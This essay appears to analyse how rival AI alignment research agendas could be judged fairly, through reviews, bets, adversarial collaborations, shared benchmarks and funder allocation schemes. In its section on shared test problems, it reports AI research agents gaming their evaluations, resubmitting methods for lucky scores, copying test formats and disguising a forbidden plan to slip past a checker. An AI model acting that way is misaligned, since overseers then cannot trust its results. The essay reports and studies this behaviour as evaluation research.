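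Now suppose that equally matched raters see the papers without names, and the advantage falls to 1.5. The one-point drop would come from knowing whose work it was, which is in-group bias in the plainest sense. The remaining 1.5 would come from different ideas of what good research is. Those ideas might be mistaken or might be sound judgements about what will help with superintelligence, and we couldn't tell which from the ratings alone.

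Blinding reviewers to a paper's camp would be difficult, because theorems are easy to tell from experiments, and agent foundations is so small that its researchers would probably recognise each other's work without a name on it. Blinding would be easier between two schools of interpretability, where dozens of teams use similar methods and formats.

Conferences could collect some of these ratings when they review papers. Roytburg and Miller recommend review panels that mix safety and ethics researchers. Jha and colleagues instead recommend a separate pool of reviewers for each idea of alignment. Separate pools would spare authors from reviewers who reject their aims, but each paper would then be rated only by people who share its aims.

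## How can a claim that rival work is worthless be checked?

A claim as vague as "almost nobody is working on the real problem" can't be checked until the person making it says what they expect to see if it is true and what would prove them wrong. Blind ratings could show whether a camp marks down papers because of who wrote them, but they couldn't show that a rival agenda is useless.

### Predictions a critic could get wrong

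Most dismissals could take one of the following forms. The details are invented.

- Developers won't use the work. By the end of 2028, none of the five largest AI companies will report training or monitoring a released model with a technique from this agenda.
- The method will fail above a stated capability. Probes for hidden goals will miss at least half of the goals that testers plant in any model scoring above 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.
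- Independent experts who understand the agenda will give it a quality weight near zero, say below 0.02.

Wentworth could accept the prediction about use, because he thinks most alignment research wastes effort. Ngo couldn't, because he complains that companies used the research eagerly. Use also depends on what a company wants, so a technique that makes a product more pleasant will spread whether or not it would help control a superintelligent system. A company may also adopt a technique without telling anyone.

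Anyone who shares Soares's forecast of a sudden jump in ability will object to the prediction about capability, since a method could pass every test until the jump and fail afterwards. But if they expect current methods to keep working on each new model until the jump, they can't count an ordinary failure in next year's model as support for their view. If they expect ordinary failures before the jump, they can say when, and other people can check.

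Testing the prediction about experts requires a scale that distinguishes low value from zero value. In the invented field of 20 insiders and 500 outsiders, if returns are logarithmic, lowering the weight on each outsider's work from 0.05 to zero makes the insiders' next hire look 2.25 times as valuable. A reviewer using a one-to-seven scale would probably choose one for either weight.

### Outside review: MIRI in 2016

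In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI, and it found MIRI's research so hard to judge that it organised a review. MIRI sent the five results from the previous 18 months that it considered most noteworthy, all from agent foundations. Four were papers, one of them still a draft, and MIRI had not yet written up the fifth. Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, or how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to check. The other was about designing a system that can reason reliably about computations like its own.

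The funder's four technical advisers were Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and two of them read each paper. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

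Most reviewers found the work technically difficult but unimpressive, though one paper's outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers compared the five results, taken together, to what a clever graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial, and strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI with deep learning within 20 years. The funder called its low opinion of the agenda's value "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of the agenda could be very valuable if pursued well.

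The academics helped to judge only how much progress MIRI had made, while the advisers also judged whether its problems mattered. When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it mentioned that four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on practical safety problems in machine learning, and that the funder wanted to support related work. These were the same four advisers who had judged MIRI's problems. So the finding closest to "this agenda is worthless" came from people who were promoting a different agenda.

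Christiano had closer ties to MIRI than the others and was the most optimistic about its work. Open Philanthropy thought this might be because he had been thinking about the subject longest and understood it better. Li's study of grant committees suggests favouritism as another possible explanation, since it found that reviewers close to an applicant judged more accurately but also showed favouritism.

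MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the lukewarm reviews should not have changed anyone's opinion of its progress, because they were equally likely either way. MIRI deserves some credit for saying this in advance, when good reviews could still have proved it wrong. But a group that had made no progress could make the same prediction and be right. One way to settle such a dispute would be to have each reviewer summarize the agenda, and to count the reviewer's rating only if the agenda's supporters say the summary is fair.

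The funder had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but it gave $500,000. Its reasons for the grant had little to do with the quality of the papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail when few others were paying attention, it attracted people to the field, and its pessimism about standard methods was unusual enough to be useful. The funder was also unsure of its verdict, and it wrote that it probably wouldn't still be renewing the grant in two or three years without a stronger case.

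Open Philanthropy renewed its grant to MIRI after one year and gave two and a half times as much per year. It said the biggest change was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less about how a large one would look. It was still sceptical because of the balance of its advisers' opinions.

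One enthusiastic reviewer is weak evidence if a funder keeps asking until it finds one. If each reader has a 10% chance of loving a worthless result, the chance that at least one of 13 readers (the four advisers, the eight outside reviewers and this researcher) loves it is about 75%. But this researcher was reviewing logical induction, which MIRI hadn't written up in 2016. Only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed it then, from a presentation, because MIRI had asked the funder to keep it confidential. So this researcher wasn't contradicting the outside academics, who had never seen it.

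In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years to its support for MIRI, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. It wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. By then its case rested on a 2017 claim that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", which hardly any review could refute. The advisers' statement about deep learning is easier to check because its 20-year period ends in 2036.

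### A bet between opponents

Yudkowsky and Christiano have disagreed for years about how suddenly AI will become powerful. In November 2021 they looked for a question on which their forecasts differed and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that, at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, an AI system built beforehand would win a gold medal under the students' time limits. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%.

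Christiano and Yudkowsky bet reputation, which Christiano measured in bits. He later took Yudkowsky's probability that an AI would win gold as exactly 16%, against his own 8%. If an AI won gold, an observer who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, a gain of one bit. If none did, Christiano would gain a factor of only 1.1, or about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

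Yudkowsky won. On 19 July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Wei's account that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A public prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

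The question in the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was concrete, but it still needed a long list of rules. Christiano explained on the market's page that he would give no partial credit, that a company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best, and that it had to choose its software before seeing the problems. He also had to address the deadline, which he and Yudkowsky had at different times given as "before the IMO" and "by the end of 2025". A bet on whether a theory of agency has helped anyone would need far more rules.

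Suppose a reader had 30% confidence in Yudkowsky's general picture of AI and 70% in Christiano's. If the two forecasts had followed strictly from those pictures, the result should have doubled the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's, raising the reader's confidence in it from 30% to 46%. Christiano advised against reading so much into the result because neither man had thought carefully about the question. A commenter proposed multiplying the odds by about 1.05 instead, which would raise the 30% to 31%.

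The reasons for the smaller factor are mostly specific to this bet:

- Christiano had competed at the olympiad himself, and he blamed part of his error on people's habit of overestimating how hard the tasks in their own field are for a machine.
- He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result didn't favour either man's view of how to build AI.
- The 2025 contest was an odd one. Epoch AI (2025), which tracks AI progress, pointed out that it had five easy or medium problems and one exceptionally hard one. The usual mix is two easy, two medium and two hard. The models got their medals without solving the hard one, so the result did not count against Christiano's separate forecast, which gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem.

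Christiano had written that a gold medal would raise his probability of a very sudden AI takeoff from 30% to 50%. He lost the bet, but in 2026 Ngo, one of his critics, wrote in *What just happened?* that events had vindicated him on the larger question behind it, since Christiano had expected a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky predicted.

The bet also did not concern anyone's alignment research. Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for other questions to bet on. Yudkowsky named several events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model, or the world economy doubling within four years before AI destroys the world. But they found no clean disagreement that would resolve soon enough to be useful and in which Yudkowsky was the one calling something very unlikely. Christiano said he would have preferred a larger set of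 bets. If each win gives one bit of evidence, the reader who starts at 30% would need five wins in a row, on independent questions, to pass 90%.

### Opponents who choose the questions together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree on the test in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this in 2023 and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The worried participants were experts in relevant fields, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

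The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, which were questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Little of even this small movement came from the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

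Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Both groups put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI and the worried group 40%. Much of the dispute was about speed. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

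One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should shrink the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

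The sceptics said that real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like such a demonstration, so the institute could now ask the same 11 people again and learn whether they predicted their own reactions correctly. The worried group's most informative questions were more often about alignment and alignment research, so answers that would persuade one side would often not persuade the other.

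The study's participants disagreed about how dangerous AI is, and someone at either extreme could hold any opinion about whose research is useless, which limits how far the findings apply to rival agendas. Nobody seems to have run a comparable project between alignment camps, or a later one on AI risk, but the method is still used elsewhere. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), a political psychology study, used two preregistered experiments with 6,181 people in total to test three rival hypotheses about whether political ideology affects how far people change their beliefs in response to evidence.

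Political psychologists had an advantage because they could measure belief change in thousands of people immediately. Alignment researchers could run similar tests on narrower questions. For example, a theorist and an interpretability researcher might ask a third party to plant hidden goals in a series of increasingly capable models, then each write down the detection rate they expect for each model. If their predictions matched, they would learn that their disagreement was about systems nobody can test yet.

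### Ten shared test problems

Researchers can also give every method the same problem and compare the scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did this for ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. Most of the methods came from AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing ways to train a small model and seeing one another's results.

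Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, closes half the gap. They combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives 40%, where an ordinary average would give 57%. They rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

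For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and six researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their proposals after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which inflates it.

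The comparison was cheap. Each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus computing for the training. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or at most $36,000 for 30 proposals.

The study is useful for judging rival agendas mainly because it scores methods from different schools on one scale. Some of these methods came from interpretability. On jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with edits to a direction in the model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses a request. Other researchers had identified that direction in 2024. On sycophancy, according to Anthropic, the agents adjusted the model's internal activity to produce better training examples. A 2023 prediction that interpretability would never produce anything a model's trainers could use would have been wrong, at least for small models.

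The study also bears on predictions that a method will fail above a stated capability. The agents' methods kept working on a test the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones they had practised on. In another experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch index, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours the model scored 65% for alignment, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agents had been optimising for the audit that produced the score, and a two-point gap on the index is small. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The possibility that they don't is a modest version of Soares's worry that good behaviour won't last.

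#### The problems without a score

Researchers can share a test problem only if they can measure success, and the dismissals mostly concern problems where they can't. Chen and colleagues accept this limitation. They chose failures with existing benchmarks, and they contrast these with problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, where people can't easily tell whether an answer is right. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". Nguyen and Barnett narrowed the title of *PSA* in much the same way.

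Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that when AI agents take over research that people can't easily supervise, the results will contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Training pushes agents away from the mistakes reviewers catch, leaving the ones they miss. Agents that share the same weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people.

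Even on measurable problems, Chen and colleagues found that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. In others, agents built training data that copied the format of the test, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that checked it. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might succeed.

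The agents also preferred popular ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, and on power seeking 95% used one family of methods. A neglected agenda could therefore score nothing because no agent tried it. Chen and colleagues also ran two more agents that could use only methods an AI judge rated as novel. In open-ended audits, their results were much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy, so a method's low popularity did not predict how well it would work.

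Anthropic has a stake here too. Two of the three researchers worked there or in its fellowship programme, and evidence that AI can do alignment research supports the company's case for continuing to build AI. In April the company had tried a problem closer to what its critics care about, asking Claude to find ways to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes this problem as part of aligning models smarter than people.

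Critics who think the ten failures are the wrong ones could propose an eleventh. Soares might specify a test in which a model suddenly gains a new ability and others try to preserve its goals. Chen and colleagues suggest a program that would help by learning from past generations of models to predict which failures will appear in the next. A critic could make the same predictions by hand. If a camp says nobody can build a test for the problem it cares about, outsiders can't check its claim to be making progress on it either.

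### Looking back after one year and after four

LessWrong users reviewed the posts of 2024 about a year later, and Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* got a vote of −4 from one reviewer and +4 from another. The first reviewer had objected to the post in a comment when it appeared, and wrote that they basically still stood by that comment. They also noted that the field had kept growing, including many agent foundations approaches. The second had paid the post little attention at first but thought more highly of it on rereading.

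Neither reviewer gave an example of research from the intervening year that had turned out more or less useful than Wentworth implied. A year was probably too short for such examples to emerge. The review exposed factual errors and tested whether the argument still seemed interesting, but the reviewers had the same disagreement about research taste as the commenters a year earlier.

A claim that rival work is worthless is easier to test after more time has passed. The plans that Soares dismissed in 2022 included Owen Cotton-Barratt's proposal to train AI systems to be truthful. By 2026 researchers had benchmarks for whether a model says things it privately knows to be false, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' study substantially reduced that behaviour in a model with about two billion parameters and in one 4.5 times larger. So the work produced tools that people use. But Soares's objection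 was about a sudden jump in ability, and these results don't answer it, because he could have predicted all of them.

Soares also doubted that eliciting latent knowledge would work after the jump. Four years later, Chen and colleagues still list it among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Researchers haven't abandoned it, and the specialists in O'Brien and colleagues' 2025 survey rated it as important. It has produced no result that would persuade a sceptic or show that Soares was right. A funder who asked in 2022 for a verdict by 2026 would have found one agenda in use for a purpose its critic didn't care about, and this one still unresolved.

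Even when everyone agrees that a piece of research was used, its effect can be hard to judge. RLHF went into ChatGPT, and Ngo counts this as evidence that alignment researchers sped up AI. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only by imitating good conversations. In *What just happened?* Ngo responds with OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT experiment, in which people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times larger. He also notes that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF, behaved erratically. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without RLHF, so a complete record of who used it wouldn't settle the disagreement.

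The verdict also depends on whether the historian follows people or ideas. Around 2018, Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal for supervising systems too capable for people to check. According to Ngo, their engineering work on RLHF quickly lost its connection to those proposals. If he is right, a historian who followed the three men would wrongly credit their theories with ChatGPT. Judging agent foundations by where its former researchers now work risks the same mistake.

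### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

Ngo wants individuals to ask for honest public conversations about what happened and what should have happened. He doesn't want a central body to judge people's records, because he thinks no existing institution is reliable enough. He says that being open to alternatives is enough to earn his solidarity. The conversations would be easier if people had already published what they expected and what would change their minds, because otherwise people can remember having expected whatever happened.

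Before the olympiad result, Christiano listed which of his beliefs a gold medal would change and by how much. He also listed what it would not show, noting that it would reveal little about "deep facts about intelligence". The second list is unusual and valuable because it stops the winner from overstating what the result shows and the loser from understating it.

A statement like Christiano's has to add up. He gave the gold medal 8% and said it would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. His probability if no AI won gold, x, must then satisfy

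0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × x = 30%

which gives x = 28.3%. A person who says that one result would strengthen their view must accept that its absence weakens the view, even if only slightly.

The same calculation applies to dismissals. Suppose a theorist is 95% sure that work on current models is worthless for superintelligence. She says her confidence would fall to 60% if a safety method from one generation of models still worked, unchanged, on the next two generations, and she gives that outcome a 10% chance. If the method fails, she may raise her confidence only to 98.9%. Her statement shows readers that most failures should barely change her view, so she can't later present each one as a fresh reason to cut funding. An interpretability researcher who thinks agent foundations is worthless could make a similar statement by naming a theorem, a use for it in a real system and a date.

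Statements of what would change someone's mind take an afternoon to write, so they are easy to write insincerely. People can name events that will never happen, or dispute the wording if a named event occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants found it informative whether their peers changed their minds, and if everyone in a camp waits for the others to do so first, the wait could be long. Someone also has to go back and check the statements, and nobody in the field has that job.

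### The checks compared

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review (MIRI, 2016) | Weak or careless work; how much a group has produced | Whether the problem matters, if the judges have agendas of their own; value that takes long discussion to see | 12 reviewers, about 100 hours from one staff member, a day's meeting and a good deal of MIRI's time |
| Bet or forecast (olympiad) | Overconfidence about a dated, public event | Almost everything about an agenda, unless the question follows from it | A few hours to make, three and a half years to resolve, and careful rules |
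| Adversarial collaboration (Forecasting Research Institute) | Whether opponents understand each other; which evidence would move them | Disagreements that no event before 2030 would reduce | 22 people for eight weeks, roughly 1,200 hours in all |
| Shared test problems (Chen and colleagues) | Whether a method works now, on unseen tests and on somewhat larger models | Failures without a benchmark; methods nobody tries; behaviour far above today's capability | About $4 an hour per agent or $150 per person, plus computing and the work of building tests |
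| Looking back (LessWrong's review; Soares's 2022 targets) | Factual errors; whether anyone used or dropped the work | Whether its use did any good; agendas that need longer | Little labour, but years of waiting |
| Advance statements (Christiano, 2022) | Changed stories; beliefs that no evidence would move | Insincere or badly worded commitments | An afternoon, plus someone to check later |

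## How can a funder use judgements when every judge has a stake?

Bets and shared test problems take months or years to settle, but a funder has to allocate this year's money sooner. Most people who know enough to advise the funder belong to a camp. Their ratings can still help, but the funder's conclusion depends heavily on how it combines them.

### Nine ratings and two averages

Suppose a field has 50 theorists, 400 people working on current models and 150 evaluators. A funder asks each camp to give every camp, including itself, a quality weight. Each camp's weights produce an effective total, R. All the numbers are invented.

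| Judges | Weight on the 50 theorists | Weight on the 400 on current models | Weight on the 150 evaluators | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorists | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 70 |
| People on current models | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 450 |
| Evaluators | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 360 |
| Average of all three | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 293 |
| Average without self-ratings | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 140 |

Each camp gives itself full marks, so the funder may want to ignore those ratings. Doing so cuts the total from 293 to 140, because it removes the self-praise that partly offset the camps' hostility to their rivals, while the hostility remains. The 400 people on current models lose the most, falling from 207 effective people to 110, because their only remaining judges are the evaluators, who gave them 0.5, and the theorists, who gave them 0.05.

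The rule for removing bias makes the field look more neglected than two of the three camps think it is. A newcomer who counts at full weight now seems to add V/140 instead of V/293 (V measures the promise of the problem itself), which roughly doubles the apparent value of joining. The figure of 140 might still be the better one, if the camps are right about their rivals and wrong about themselves, but the ratings can't show whether they are.

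### Rescaling the judges

The same ratings that make the field look neglected, by putting R at 140, also put every group's weight below 0.3. A funder that counts existing theorists at 0.15 has no reason to count the next one at 1. With logarithmic returns, a hire of weight q adds about qV/R, so when all the weights fall together, q falls along with R and most of the apparent neglect disappears.

The same formula suggests that the funder can correct for harsh judges by dividing each camp's weights by that camp's own total before averaging. If the theorists halved all their weights, their total would halve too, so the ratios would stay the same and their general harshness would cancel out. Without rescaling, generous judges have more influence on the average because their numbers are bigger.

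| Method | Next theorist | Next person on current models | Next evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all weights | V/677 | V/568 | V/677 |
| Leave out self-ratings | V/933 | V/509 | V/933 |
| Rescale each camp, then average | V/199 | V/694 | V/871 |

The first two methods favour a hire who works on current models. Rescaling makes the next theorist look about 3.5 times as valuable as that hire, even though the ratings are the same. About 95% of the theorist's value in the bottom row comes from the theorists' own opinion that one more of them is worth V/70.

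The bottom row is also what a funder would calculate if it thought each camp equally likely to be right about everything. The next theorist is still a slightly better hire even if the funder gives the theorists' view only a 10% chance and splits the rest evenly between the other two. This is a reasonable argument for funding a small group that most people dismiss, since the gain is large if the group turns out to be right.

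But rescaling also rewards dismissal. If the theorists cut their weight for work on current models from 0.05 to zero, their total falls to 50 and the rescaled value of the next theorist rises from V/199 to V/144. The theorists then look 38% more valuable only because they rated someone else's work lower. Rescaling corrects for a camp that is harsh on everyone, including itself, but not for one that is harsh only on its rivals. It also assumes that a harsh judge is just strict, so if a camp gives everyone low marks because the whole field is doing badly, rescaling removes that warning.

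### Outsiders, ranges and turning the test round

Adding judges with no stake helps only modestly unless there are several of them. Suppose an outsider gives the three groups weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, for a total of 275. Adding this judge to the ratings that exclude self-praise raises R from 140 to 185. Three such outsiders raise it to 221, which is still below 275 because the average includes the rivals' ratings. The funder could use the outsiders alone, but independent ratings are slow to collect, and people often have no stake in alignment because they haven't worked on it.

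The funder can also decline to choose a single number and report the range. R runs from 70 to 450, which looks like hopeless disagreement. The range for each kind of hire is more useful:

- The next person on current models is worth between V/1400 (according to the theorists) and V/450 (according to that camp itself), a factor of about three.
- The next theorist is worth between V/4500 and V/70, a factor of 64.
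- The next evaluator is worth between nothing and V/360.

A cautious funder would hire the person who works on current models, whom no camp thinks useless or extraordinary. A funder willing to lose most of its bets in exchange for a few large successes might prefer the theorist. Both can use the range of judgements to see what they are betting on, but not to decide which bet to take, and a funder that already has a favourite can find support for it somewhere in a wide range. A single fanatic can also widen the range, because the most extreme judgements set its ends.

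Applying the same test to one's own agenda takes only some humility. The theorists gave work on current models 0.05 because they doubt that its findings will carry over, and the same doubt applies to their own theorems. Suppose they lower their own weight to 0.2. Their total falls from 70 to 30, so by their count the field is even emptier. Yet by their own reckoning, the value of the next theorist falls from V/70 to V/150, while that of the next person on current models rises from V/1400 to V/600.

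The same exercise would barely change the value a large camp puts on its own next hire. If the people working on current models halve the weight they give themselves, that value falls only from V/450 to V/500, because their own numbers make up most of the total they divide by. The value they put on the next theorist nearly doubles, from V/4500 to V/2500.

Each camp would like to pick the test for judging research. Theorists ask whether a result would still hold if models became much more capable, and researchers who work on current models ask whether anyone has used it. A funder could collect one test from each camp and make every camp answer all of them. Nobody can force the answers to be honest, but a theorist who gives theory full marks on the theorists' test and experiments almost none would have to explain why in writing.

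### Following the most enthusiastic judge

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) combines conflicting judgements through a formal method called the S-process, where the S stands for simulation. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. Instead of voting on applications, each judge, called a recommender, draws a curve for every applicant they evaluate, showing how much good the next dollar would do as the grant grows.

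An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn and directs money to whatever each one's curves rank highest, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained. The recommenders discuss their disagreements, choosing topics by vote, and revise their curves until the last meeting. The donors, mainly Tallinn, draw their own curves for how much money to entrust to each recommender, and they have the final say.

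The fund designed the process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everybody finds acceptable. In the three-camp field, with one recommender from each camp and equal budgets, the theorists' zero for evaluators would do the evaluators no harm, because the evaluators' own recommender would fund them anyway. The process therefore has the opposite effect to leaving out self-ratings, since it makes hostility nearly harmless but leaves self-praise intact. A small camp survives if one recommender supports it, however little the others think of it.

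Objections have little effect once the curves are final. A recommender who objects to a grant can publicly disendorse it, and the fund marks the grant with an asterisk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio with two asterisks, which mean that at least two recommenders objected.

Since 2024 the fund has included an artificial judge, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which rescales the recommenders' curves so that each has equal influence, then averages them. It directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that the fund recommended in 2025, about a tenth, so most of the money still depended on particular recommenders' enthusiasm.

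MIRI's results show how much can depend on a few judges. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had a main panel of six recommenders, including Soares, and two specialised panels of three, one for freedom and one for fairness. Of the $1.607 million the fund recommended for MIRI, $1.561 million came from the freedom panel and $46,000 from the main panel. The fairness panel and the synthetic judge recommended nothing for it. A year earlier, MIRI's total was $54,000, all from the freedom panel, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

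Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson sat on that panel in both years, so a complete change of judges doesn't explain the thirtyfold rise. MIRI's plans may have changed, and the panel directed about four times as much money in 2025 as in 2024. A recommender who likes an applicant may still give it zero, because the recommenders take turns and someone else may already have given it enough.

The rest of the 2025 figures reflect the donor's judgement. The three freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, against an advance estimate of $2–4 million. That was almost as much as the six on the main panel directed, and nearly eight times as much as the three on the fairness panel. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each judge, so he can give less weight to a partisan one, but his own sympathies then matter more than anyone else's. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi describes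 a recommender's job as judging charities by Tallinn's goals.

The fund also makes some of its grants depend on other donors. All but $215,000 of the grant it recommended for MIRI was a promise to match, dollar for dollar, what MIRI raised elsewhere by the end of 2025. Matching brings in the judgement of donors who give their own money, but existing supporters can meet the condition as well as new ones.

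#### The cost of changing judges

Changing the recommenders between rounds keeps one camp from controlling the money for long, but new judges know less. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a complaint by a recommender in that year's round, describes colleagues with no grant-making experience and nobody responsible for following applicants from year to year. The round had about 200 applications, and the recommender spent much longer on the job than the 30 hours the fund had said to expect.

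This recommender also thought some others drew curves that didn't match their own views. One person's curves implied that no applicant could do any good with more than $1.7 million, and the person changed them after being challenged. Another recommender, who might have been that person, thought the original curves made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the criticism. A member of the fund's staff replied that recommenders had to form an opinion on only 50 applications and could divide up the closer investigations.

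Even this critic thought the grants probably achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. The critic also liked the basic idea of funding each of several perspectives' best options while the donor gives up little power. But recommenders who want larger budgets have to persuade the donor. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* describes them as competing to do so, which gives a judge with a stake a reason to sound more certain than the evidence allows.

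### Dividing money between worldviews

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, divides its money among worldviews before anyone rates a grant. It calls a worldview "a highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) set of beliefs" that favours a certain kind of giving. *Worldview Diversification* lists four that currently guide it: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. It gives each a share according to how credible it seems overall and says it has no precise formula. An earlier version, set out in Karnofsky's *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018), also considered how much was at stake under each worldview and what supporters of the different worldviews might agree was fair to one another.

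The funder began dividing its money partly because of a disagreement that resembles the one about quality weights. Some people think a chicken's suffering counts for nothing compared with a human's, and others think it counts for at least 1 to 10% as much. Work against factory farming looks worthless on the first view and may look far better than any health programme on the second. When the money is divided, neither side loses all its funding because of the other's estimate.

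If a funder applied the same method to the three camps, the theorists' rating of zero would not reduce the evaluators' funding. But each camp would spend its share by its own standards, so its opinion of its own work would go untested. In practice, the funding categories are too broad to keep one alignment camp's judgements from affecting another's funding. All of Coefficient Giving's AI safety work falls under catastrophic risk, so the views of staff in that area on agent foundations or interpretability determine how nearly all of the money is spent. Dividing money by cause may therefore entrench bias within a cause, even though it limits bias between causes.

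#### Does an even split reward weak agendas?

One objection to dividing money between camps is that it funds weak agendas just for existing. If a funder splits $60 million evenly between the three camps, each gets $20 million, or $400,000 per theorist and $50,000 per person working on current models. If ten people with a hopeless idea then declare themselves a fourth camp, they receive $15 million, or $1.5 million each, even if everybody else gives them a weight of zero. The theorists could also collect two shares by splitting into two camps, so an even division rewards people for redrawing the boundaries.

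Coefficient Giving raises an objection to its own practice of spreading money across worldviews. If one worldview had far better opportunities than the rest, the right strategy would be to put all the money behind it. Investors diversify partly because they can go bankrupt, and philanthropists have no equivalent reason to avoid risk. Coefficient Giving mainly replies that worldviews disagree about what matters, and that no amount of evidence can settle that disagreement.

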